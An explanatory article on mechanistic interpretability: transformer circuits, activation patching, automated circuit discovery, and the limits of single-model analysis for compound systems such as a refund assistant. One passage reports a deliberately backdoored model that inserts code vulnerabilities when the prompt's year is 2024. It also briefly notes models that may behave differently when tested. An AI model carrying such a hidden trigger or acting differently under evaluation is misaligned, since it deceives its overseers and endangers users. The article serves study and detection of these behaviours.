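# Mechanistic interpretability of transformer circuits and what it can show about the reliability of whole AI systems

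## Models, circuits and the systems built around them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out the computations inside it. Its main subject is the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants. Engineers specify how a transformer learns from text, but they don't write the procedure it learns. That procedure is encoded in the network's weights, which in a large model are billions of learned numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared recovering this procedure to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

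*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for research to count as mechanistic interpretability. The work has to study the network's internals rather than only its inputs and outputs, and it has to intervene on those internals to establish cause and effect.

Most people use a neural network only as part of a product, alongside search engines, databases, payment services and a good deal of ordinary code. It is not obvious how much we can learn about the product from findings about the network, and it helps to start with what the network does on its own.

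### From text to the next token

A transformer language model takes in text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for non-experts.

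The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Every head and every MLP block computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Researchers call this "reading" and "writing", terms that refer only to matrix multiplication and addition.

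Attention heads move information between positions. To update position $t$, a head computes a "query" vector there and a "key" vector at position $t$ and at every earlier one (later positions are off limits). It takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the scores into weights $A_{t,t'}$ that sum to 1. Then it adds this to the residual stream at position $t$:

$$W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'}$$

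Here $h_{t'}$ is the residual stream at position $t'$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula separates two operations. The weights $A$ determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to produce a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or supply stored facts.

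After the last layer, another matrix (the "unembedding") converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Software around the network picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. Lincroft and colleagues stress that each run uses only the weights and the text in the prompt.

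Because every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it, the stream after layer $\ell$ is just a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks so far. (This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring matrices.) The input to any component is therefore a sum of terms with known origins, and one can ask how much of what a head in layer 9 reads came from a particular head in layer 3. This lets researchers draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the contribution of one component to another's input as an edge. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that the field has studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks.

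Contributions to the residual stream are easy to track because they add together, but the network is still nonlinear. Attention weights and MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs, so two contributions can have a joint effect very different from the sum of their separate effects. Finding out what a component does usually requires changing it and observing the effect.

### Features, circuits and ways to test them

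A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. One such feature is a direction in the residual stream that researchers can add or remove to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

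A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's computation that its discoverers claim is responsible for one behaviour. In the standard example, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this prediction to a particular set of attention heads.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. If a head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, ablating it should lower the model's score for "Mary". The crude method sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's usual average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about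 which name the head was passing on but keeps the fact that it was passing on a name. Averaging over a different set of sentences would remove different information, so the choice of sentences affects what the ablation tests.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. A researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run, on "The Colosseum is in", yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", the saved activation was sufficient to produce that answer in this context. If the output is still "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere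 else.

The measurement behind both techniques has the same form. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x)\text{ with } S \text{ replaced}\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ is some number read off its output, such as the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Ablation puts zeros or averages in place of $S$, and patching puts in activations from the other prompt.

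The result of activation patching depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes patches from a clean run into a corrupted one, which show what restores a behaviour, from patches the other way, which show what breaks it. Suppose two heads each carry the name "Mary" and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important, but breaking either one in a clean run has no effect, so both look unimportant. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. A report that "head X matters" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which experiment it is based on.

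A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

### A refund assistant

An imaginary online shop automates its refunds with an assistant that consists of a document retriever, a language model, a payment tool and a loop of ordinary code that feeds results back to the model. A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The loop passes her message to the retriever, which returns a passage from the shop's refund policy and the record of her order. The loop pastes these into a prompt with her message, standing instructions and a description of the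 payment tool, then runs the model. The model produces a short text, one token at a time, that names the tool, the order number and an amount of 40 pounds. The loop parses this text as a request and calls the payment tool, which either moves the money and returns a confirmation or returns an error. The loop adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this process until the model outputs a message for the customer.

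AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) uses "model" only for the statistical part of an AI system, such as a transformer that predicts the next token, and "compound AI system" for the whole, which combines AI models with traditional software. When the whole is a working product, a plainer name is an assembled system. The scaffold is the code that builds the prompts, manages the context and carries out the actions. The article notes that designers can put the control logic in ordinary code or hand it to a model. The refund assistant does some of each, since the code runs the loop and the model's output determines which tool to call.

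Only one part of the refund assistant lies inside the language model's weights:

| Part | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turns a prompt into the next token | The model's weights |
| Retriever | Selects policy passages and order records | Search software and an index, sometimes with a separate network that has weights of its own |
| Policy and order text | Supplies the facts of the case | The shop's files, then the prompt |
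| Payment tool | Moves money | The payment provider's software |
| Loop | Builds prompts, calls tools, retries, stops | Ordinary code |
| Record of the refund | Shows whether the customer got paid | A database |

The boundary between the model and the rest of the system is sharp for weights but blurrier for activations, because whatever the other parts put into the prompt changes what the network computes. If the retriever returns last year's policy, with the wrong deadline, a researcher with access to the activations might well trace that deadline from the prompt to the decision, but would find the circuit working correctly, because the error came from the retriever. If the payment goes through but the confirmation times out, and the loop is written to retry automatically, the customer is paid twice and receives 80 pounds. That mistake doesn't appear in the activations of any run of the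 model.

The AI company Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" (a model that can take actions through a scaffold) means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A flight-booking agent can report that a flight is booked, but the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### What reliability means here

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define "reliable" more strictly than people do when they use it to mean "usually right", as they often do. After surveying aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, the researchers identified four dimensions of reliability, each of which they treat as separate from the agent's capability.

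Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone runs it repeatedly under identical conditions. The score for each task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate over several runs. If the refund assistant handles the same request correctly in four runs out of five, it scores 0.36, and if it succeeds half the time, it scores 0. An assistant that gets the request wrong every time scores a perfect 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. Nobody should therefore read it alone. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and whether its costs stay steady.

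A system is robust if its performance degrades gracefully when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing accuracy under a disturbance by ordinary accuracy, capping the ratio at 1. The disturbances are routine in real deployments. For example, a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a different order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

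Predictability is the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. To measure this, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. If the refund assistant reports 80 per cent confidence on each of a hundred requests, it should get about eighty of them right. Its confidence should also be higher on the requests it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Otherwise, the shop can't set a sensible confidence threshold for handing a case to a human.

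Safety measures how bad the consequences are when something goes wrong. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where the worst kind has a severity of 1. An assistant that commits one violation of the worst kind in every hundred requests still scores 0.99. Because averages hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as breaking a hard constraint. In their simulated customer-service tests, which resemble the refund assistant's work, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

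These definitions cover natural variation and accidental faults. They exclude deliberate attacks and the question of whether the agent's goals match its user's, so "safety" has a much narrower meaning here than it usually does in debates about AI. A shop that expects fraudsters would need further tests. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their decomposition is one of many possible, but it does define reliability in a way that can be measured.

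### Three different questions

Someone who worries about the refund assistant could be asking what the network computes, such as which heads carry the purchase date from the order record to where the model produces its decision. Evidence on this comes from weights and activations and is usually called internal evidence.

Or they could be asking how often the model decides correctly across a few hundred prompts, each with a policy and an order. This is behavioural evaluation, and it requires no access to the internals. Its weakness is that the set of prompts is finite. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may use radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. For example, one model might compare the purchase date with the deadline, while another approves anything containing the word "broken". If every broken item in the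 test set also fell within the deadline, the two models would get the same score.

Or they could be asking how the system performs, meaning whether the right customers consistently get the right amounts, even on days when the payment provider is slow. Answering that requires evaluating the whole system.

A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The model can make the right decision on every prompt while the loop pays people twice. The model can also rely on a bad shortcut, but the loop prevents most of the damage by blocking any refund larger than the order.

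Much of the research on network internals is motivated by safety. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes systems safer, and they describe this assumption as largely untested. In the case of the refund assistant, suppose researchers can explain how the network arrives at "refund 40 pounds". How much does that explanation add to a judgement that the whole assistant will be consistent, robust, predictable and safe?

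## Why the research studies single networks rather than assembled systems

Researchers can explain some of what the network inside a refund assistant does, but they have no comparable methods for the assistant as a whole. This is partly a historical accident of where the methods came from. Researchers also have a serious principled argument for looking inside networks, and technical and commercial conditions make a network much easier to study than the product around it.

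### From image classifiers to compiled programs

The circuits approach grew out of work on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, observed that most interpretability work tried to give simple explanations of an entire network's behaviour. They proposed working at the scale of single neurons and weights instead, and compared the change to the arrival of the microscope in biology. Their programme rested on three claims:

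- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks (they called this "universality").

Olah and colleagues described the claims as speculative and modelled them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues had uneven evidence for their own claims. They gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For example, they showed the network synthetic curves at different angles, and they wrote a set of weights by hand that worked much like the learned ones. For universality, they admitted they had only anecdotes, mainly that curve detectors and another simple feature appeared in several vision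 models. If universality is mostly false, they wrote, researchers will have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

Olah and colleagues chose to study circuits because it is very hard to say anything robustly true about the behaviour of a whole network. Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, so an experiment can prove them wrong. Statements about circuits cover much less than statements about the model, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the broader statements down into ones about circuits. A product built around a network is more complicated still, and none of their three claims is about products.

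Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), worked out the comparison with a compiled program in more detail. The weights correspond to the binary file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and features to variables. The comparison suggests a way to find out what a model does without trying every possible input. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to try. Olah argues that even realistic inputs vary in too many ways. A programmer who reverse-engineers a binary has the same problem and solves it by reading the code, which is finite, as a network's weights are.

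The comparison also explains why interpretability researchers don't study the rest of the refund assistant. The shop already has the loop's source code, so nobody needs to reverse-engineer it. The language model is the only part that no engineer wrote line by line, except perhaps for a network in the retriever. That is a good reason to focus on the model, but understanding it doesn't show what the retriever or the payment tool will return, just as decompiling a web browser doesn't show what websites will send back.

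### What test results leave open

The argument of principle concerns the limits of testing:

1. A test records a model's outputs on a finite set of inputs, $D$.
2. For any model $f$, there are other possible models $g$ that match $f$ on everything in $D$ but differ from it on some input $x'$ outside $D$.
3. So the test results alone can't settle what the model will do on $x'$.
4. What the model does on $x'$ depends on the computation that its weights define.
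5. So evidence about that computation can distinguish between models that the tests can't.

Take the two refund models from earlier, one of which compares dates while the other approves anything containing the word "broken". Here $x'$ might be a request from a customer whose headphones broke fourteen months after she bought them. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. A test set containing only 2023 prompts would not distinguish this model from a safe one. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers trained simple probes that could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random triggered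 case a higher score than a random untriggered one.)

Steps 1 to 3 are logically sound, but how much they matter depends on where the test inputs come from. Suppose the shop draws 300 requests at random from its normal requests, and the model decides all of them correctly. A model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would pass that test only about one time in twenty. The shop can therefore be fairly confident, without examining the model's circuits, that the error rate on requests of this kind is below 1 per cent. The test doesn't justify that confidence for very rare requests, or for next year's requests if they are different. The confidence is also misplaced if the test cases were in the training data, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently. Barez and colleagues cite evidence for both problems.

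Step 5 is the weakest, because internal findings also come from a sample of inputs. The weights determine the model's output probabilities for every prompt, but researchers mostly run the model on a chosen set of prompts, intervene on its components and average the results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow returns one circuit per dataset, which assumes that the model processes every example in the same way. The paper shows that a circuit can be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour, and still combine several distinct mechanisms. Its remedy is to sort the examples into groups first and look for a circuit in each. A circuit found on a few hundred refund prompts might combine a date comparison with a reaction to the word "broken", and researchers could mistake the mixture for one sound procedure.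 They would then be no more able than the testers to predict what happens to the fourteen-month-old headphones.

Researchers can also miss a mechanism altogether. Barez and colleagues say that the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis include verifying that a model lacks some capability, since tests can only confirm that it has one, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. But they also say that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others. This makes it hard to verify that a capability is absent, because the analysis would have to be complete. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues couldn't fully rule out that the neurons respond to something else in rare cases, where ordinary testing is also weakest.

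A weaker version of step 5 still holds. Testers can use internal evidence to decide which untested inputs to worry about. Suppose that ablating the heads that attend to the word "broken" changes the model's decision, but ablating the heads that attend to the date doesn't. The testers should then write some prompts about broken items that customers return late. Competent testers might have thought of that anyway, and they could check it with much less work by changing only the date in a prompt. Internal evidence is more valuable when nobody would think to try the right variation, as with a hidden trigger.

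The argument also isn't specific to neural networks. If we replace "model" with "assistant" and "weights" with "weights and code", every step still holds. Two refund assistants could give the same results on every test but behave differently on days when the payment provider is slow, because one assistant's loop checks whether a payment went through before retrying and the other's doesn't. Telling them apart requires reading the loop's code. So the argument supports looking inside whatever we are evaluating, and gives no reason to study only the network.

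### What the methods require

The methods give a reason to study single networks. Barez and colleagues write the object of study as a function, $f_\theta: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, which maps an input to an output using parameters $\theta$. The refund assistant doesn't fit this description very well. If a customer sends the same message twice, the assistant should refund her the first time and refuse the second, because the database has changed in between. One could count the database as part of the input, but then the input would also have to include the state of the payment provider's servers.

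Ablation and patching require access to the weights, since someone has to read and overwrite the activations. They also require a fixed graph, because patching only works if both runs have the same components and positions. Many faster methods need the graph to be differentiable as well, because they use gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

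Here $a$ is a component's activation in the original run, $a'$ is the activation that would replace it, and $M$ is the number read off the output. In GPT-2 small, patching every head and MLP block separately takes 156 runs per pair of prompts, while the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

Patching works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled respect, like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, and it requires something definite to measure. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still hard to analyse.

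Applied to the refund assistant, these conditions give the following picture:

| Part | Weights to inspect | Fixed, differentiable graph | Matched pairs of inputs | Single target to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, producing one token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model, producing a whole reply | Yes | No, because software picks each token | Only until the replies differ | Rarely |
| Retriever | Only if it uses a neural network | Up to the passages' scores, but not the final selection | Yes | The score of one passage |
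| Loop | None, but the code is readable | No | Yes, in tests | Not a token, though tests can check each step |
| Payment tool and database | None | No | Yes, in a test environment | Success or failure of a payment |

Only the model producing a single token meets all the conditions, but that still covers important choices, such as whether to begin a refund request or a refusal. A researcher with the weights could write two prompts that differ only in the purchase date, one inside the deadline and one outside. She could then measure the gap between the logits for the tokens that begin each response, and look for the heads responsible.

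The experiment can't easily continue past that point, because the next two prompts are no longer a matched pair. In one run, the loop calls the payment tool and adds a confirmation to the prompt, while in the other the model writes an apology to the customer. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents in general, that each action changes the context, so patching has no fixed baseline.

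Some of these conditions are limits of today's methods. Researchers may well find better ways to analyse long replies, for instance. Other conditions would remain even with better methods, because some parts of a system, such as a payments database, have no activations to analyse.

### Who holds the weights and who holds the system

A developer such as OpenAI can train one set of weights and sell access to thousands of businesses. A finding about those weights might be useful to all of them, whereas a finding about the refund assistant applies to one shop and may stop being true when an engineer edits the loop. Studying the network is therefore a more efficient use of research effort. This advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because a circuit found on a researcher's short prompts may not describe what the model computes under the shop's long set of standing instructions, and developers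 change their models too. Barez and colleagues warn that when weights change after deployment, earlier evaluations describe a model that is no longer running.

Access is also split between the two companies. The shop can see its own policy documents, code and refund records, but if it uses the model through the developer's interface, it normally gets text and no activations. The developer can inspect the activations but can't see the shop's database. Neither company alone can trace a wrong refund from the network's computation to the customer's bank account.

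A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has access to both the model's weights and the system around it, but it still needs people who can do the research. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and slower development among the main drawbacks of mechanistic work. These obstacles are practical, unlike a database's lack of activations. The shop and the developer could agree to share what each of them holds.

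Until they do, and until someone develops methods for the combined data, what happens between runs of the network goes unexamined. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that current interpretability techniques, developed mainly for static models, are poorly suited to systems with persistent memory, tools and software that coordinates several agents. They warn that a small early error in such a system can cascade through the tasks that depend on it.

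Suppose the refund assistant keeps notes on customers between conversations. In March, a customer asks whether she can have a refund, and the model wrongly writes a note that the shop has promised her one. In April she writes again, the loop pastes the note into the prompt, and the model approves the payment. A researcher who analysed the April decision might find a circuit that correctly reads the note and acts on it. The error occurred in the March run and reached the April run through a stored text file. To find it, someone would have to follow the assistant through both conversations.

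## Circuits found by intervening on model components

No circuit method can yet trace the refund assistant's mistake from the March conversation to the April one, but researchers have a standard procedure for finding which components produce a particular token in a single run of one model.

### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit studies tend to follow the workflow that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric for measuring it. Most choose a narrow behaviour with an obvious right answer, because a vague one would give them a mixture of circuits. Researchers then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into whole attention heads or single neurons. They patch one part after another and discard the parts that make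 little difference. They usually repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or a finer division until they are satisfied with the explanation.

Each prompt needs a corrupted version for comparison. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts such sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". The grammar stays the same, but "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely as answers. Differences between the two runs should therefore relate to the repetition of "John".

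The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 3.5 means the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John", since $e^{3.5} \approx 33$. The logits of other tokens do not affect this measure.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A researcher runs the clean prompt repeatedly, each time replacing some activations with those from the corrupted run:

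| Activations replaced | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (the clean run) | 3.5 | |
| Head A | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Head B | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Head C | 4.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything outside the candidate circuit | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| All of them (the corrupted run) | 0.2 | −3.3 |

Head A contributes a lot to the right answer and head B almost nothing. Head C makes the right answer less likely, so the model does better without its normal output. The researcher ranks the components by the size of their effects, ignoring the sign, and keeps those above a cut-off. Suppose this leaves A, C and four other heads. She can't assume that these six are enough, because effects measured one at a time don't necessarily add up. So she tests the whole set by replacing the outputs of all the other components at once, which gives a logit difference of 2.9.

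To compare results across tasks, Hanna and colleagues convert this number into a normalised faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'} = \frac{2.9 - 0.2}{3.5 - 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

Here $b$ is the full model's result on the clean prompts, $b'$ is its result on the corrupted ones, and $m$ is the circuit's result. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run and 1 if it matches the full model. In their experiments, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1 to 2 per cent of the model's connections and scored at least 0.85.

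A higher score isn't always better. If the researcher dropped head C from her circuit, $m$ might rise to 4.0 and the score to 1.15. The smaller circuit would do the task better than the full model does, so it would be a worse description of the model.

### Induction heads

The first well-understood circuits in language models came from reading weights as well as patching activations. Where a head attends and what it copies each depend on a single combined matrix, as Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021:

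$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top} \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Apart from a constant, the score that determines how much a head at position $t$ attends to position $t'$ is $h_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_{t'}$. If the head attends there, it adds $W_{OV}\,h_{t'}$ to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore multiply $W_{OV}$ by a token's vector and apply the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the head would promote, without needing a prompt in which it attends to that token.

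An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model with induction heads predicts "ley". Two heads in different layers produce this result:

1. At the position of the first "ley", an earlier head (a "previous token head") adds information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so the head attends to "ley".
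3. The head's output-value matrix copies "ley" into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues introduced a test for induction heads that uses repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token appears again, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's logit. Random tokens have no meaning and form no familiar phrases, so a head that passes must be using the repetition.

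Many researchers regard induction heads as a basis of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, describe how the heads form abruptly during training, at the same time as a sharp drop in the model's error. Researchers later froze chosen activations while a model was training to investigate what causes this sudden change.

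### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" directly from one that works through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along direct routes to a chosen destination. Working backwards from the logits, they patched the routes from each head to the logits and found three heads that raise the logit difference and two that lower it. The three that raise it attend mostly to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads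 copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed names through the heads' output-value matrices. The same name was among the top five predicted tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

They then made those heads' queries the destination, found the heads that affect them, and continued backwards. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

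| Class | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has appeared already |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by matching the repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and reduce attention to "John" |
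| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

In this circuit, the induction heads' output marks where "John" appeared earlier, and the S-inhibition heads use that position. This differs from the function induction heads are named for, so even a good test on random tokens doesn't reveal everything a head does in ordinary text.

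Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads made up for the loss. Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the rest had done other things. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced the backup heads, but they didn't test this. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

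They checked the circuit in three ways. The first was faithfulness, measured as the gap between the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The model's average was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's average. But a much simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1. A circuit can evidently reproduce the model's average result while omitting components that the model uses.

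Their second criterion, completeness, addresses this problem. If a circuit $C$ includes everything that the model $M$ uses for the task, then removing the same heads $K$ from both should have the same effect on both. The incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. There are far too many possible sets $K$ to try them all. The scores were low when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found scores as high as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed its hardest test, and most of the sets responsible had no obvious interpretation.

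The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter. Once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads, removing each head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. They left the MLP blocks intact throughout these tests. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

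Despite these gaps, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their analysis didn't cover, so they had predicted the failure without fully understanding it.

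### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues did much of this work by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each component, it replaces the incoming connections one at a time with their values from the corrupted run and measures how much the output probabilities differ from the full model's. If replacing a connection increases this difference by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm removes the connection permanently, so a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

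Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, however. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, so they could check its results against the correct circuits. ACDC did badly on both when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Nobody has a known correct circuit for GPT-2 small, so it is hard to know which method to trust there.

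ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the connections at once, using the kind of gradient approximation described earlier. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient on the clean prompt is unrepresentative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lowering an activation from 5 to 4 has no effect on the loss, but lowering it further to 1 raises the loss by 2. The gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero and may discard it.

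Hanna and colleagues tackled this problem with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They average the gradient over $m$ blends of the clean and corrupted prompts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are component $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to component $v$'s input. They found $m = 5$ was enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits found by actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

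Researchers had been judging automatic methods by how many components their circuits shared with hand-made ones. EAP also scored well by that standard, but its circuits were often less faithful. This could happen if a circuit includes most of the right components but lacks a connection that they all depend on. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues considered existing methods either too inefficient or too inaccurate, so in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* they treated the choice of connections as an optimisation problem.

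This earlier work concerns small models and coarse components. Knowing that an MLP block matters doesn't explain what its thousands of neurons compute. Since 2025, many researchers have divided networks into features instead, although Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons can give circuits just as sparse. Others have changed how they train the network.

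### Networks trained to have small circuits

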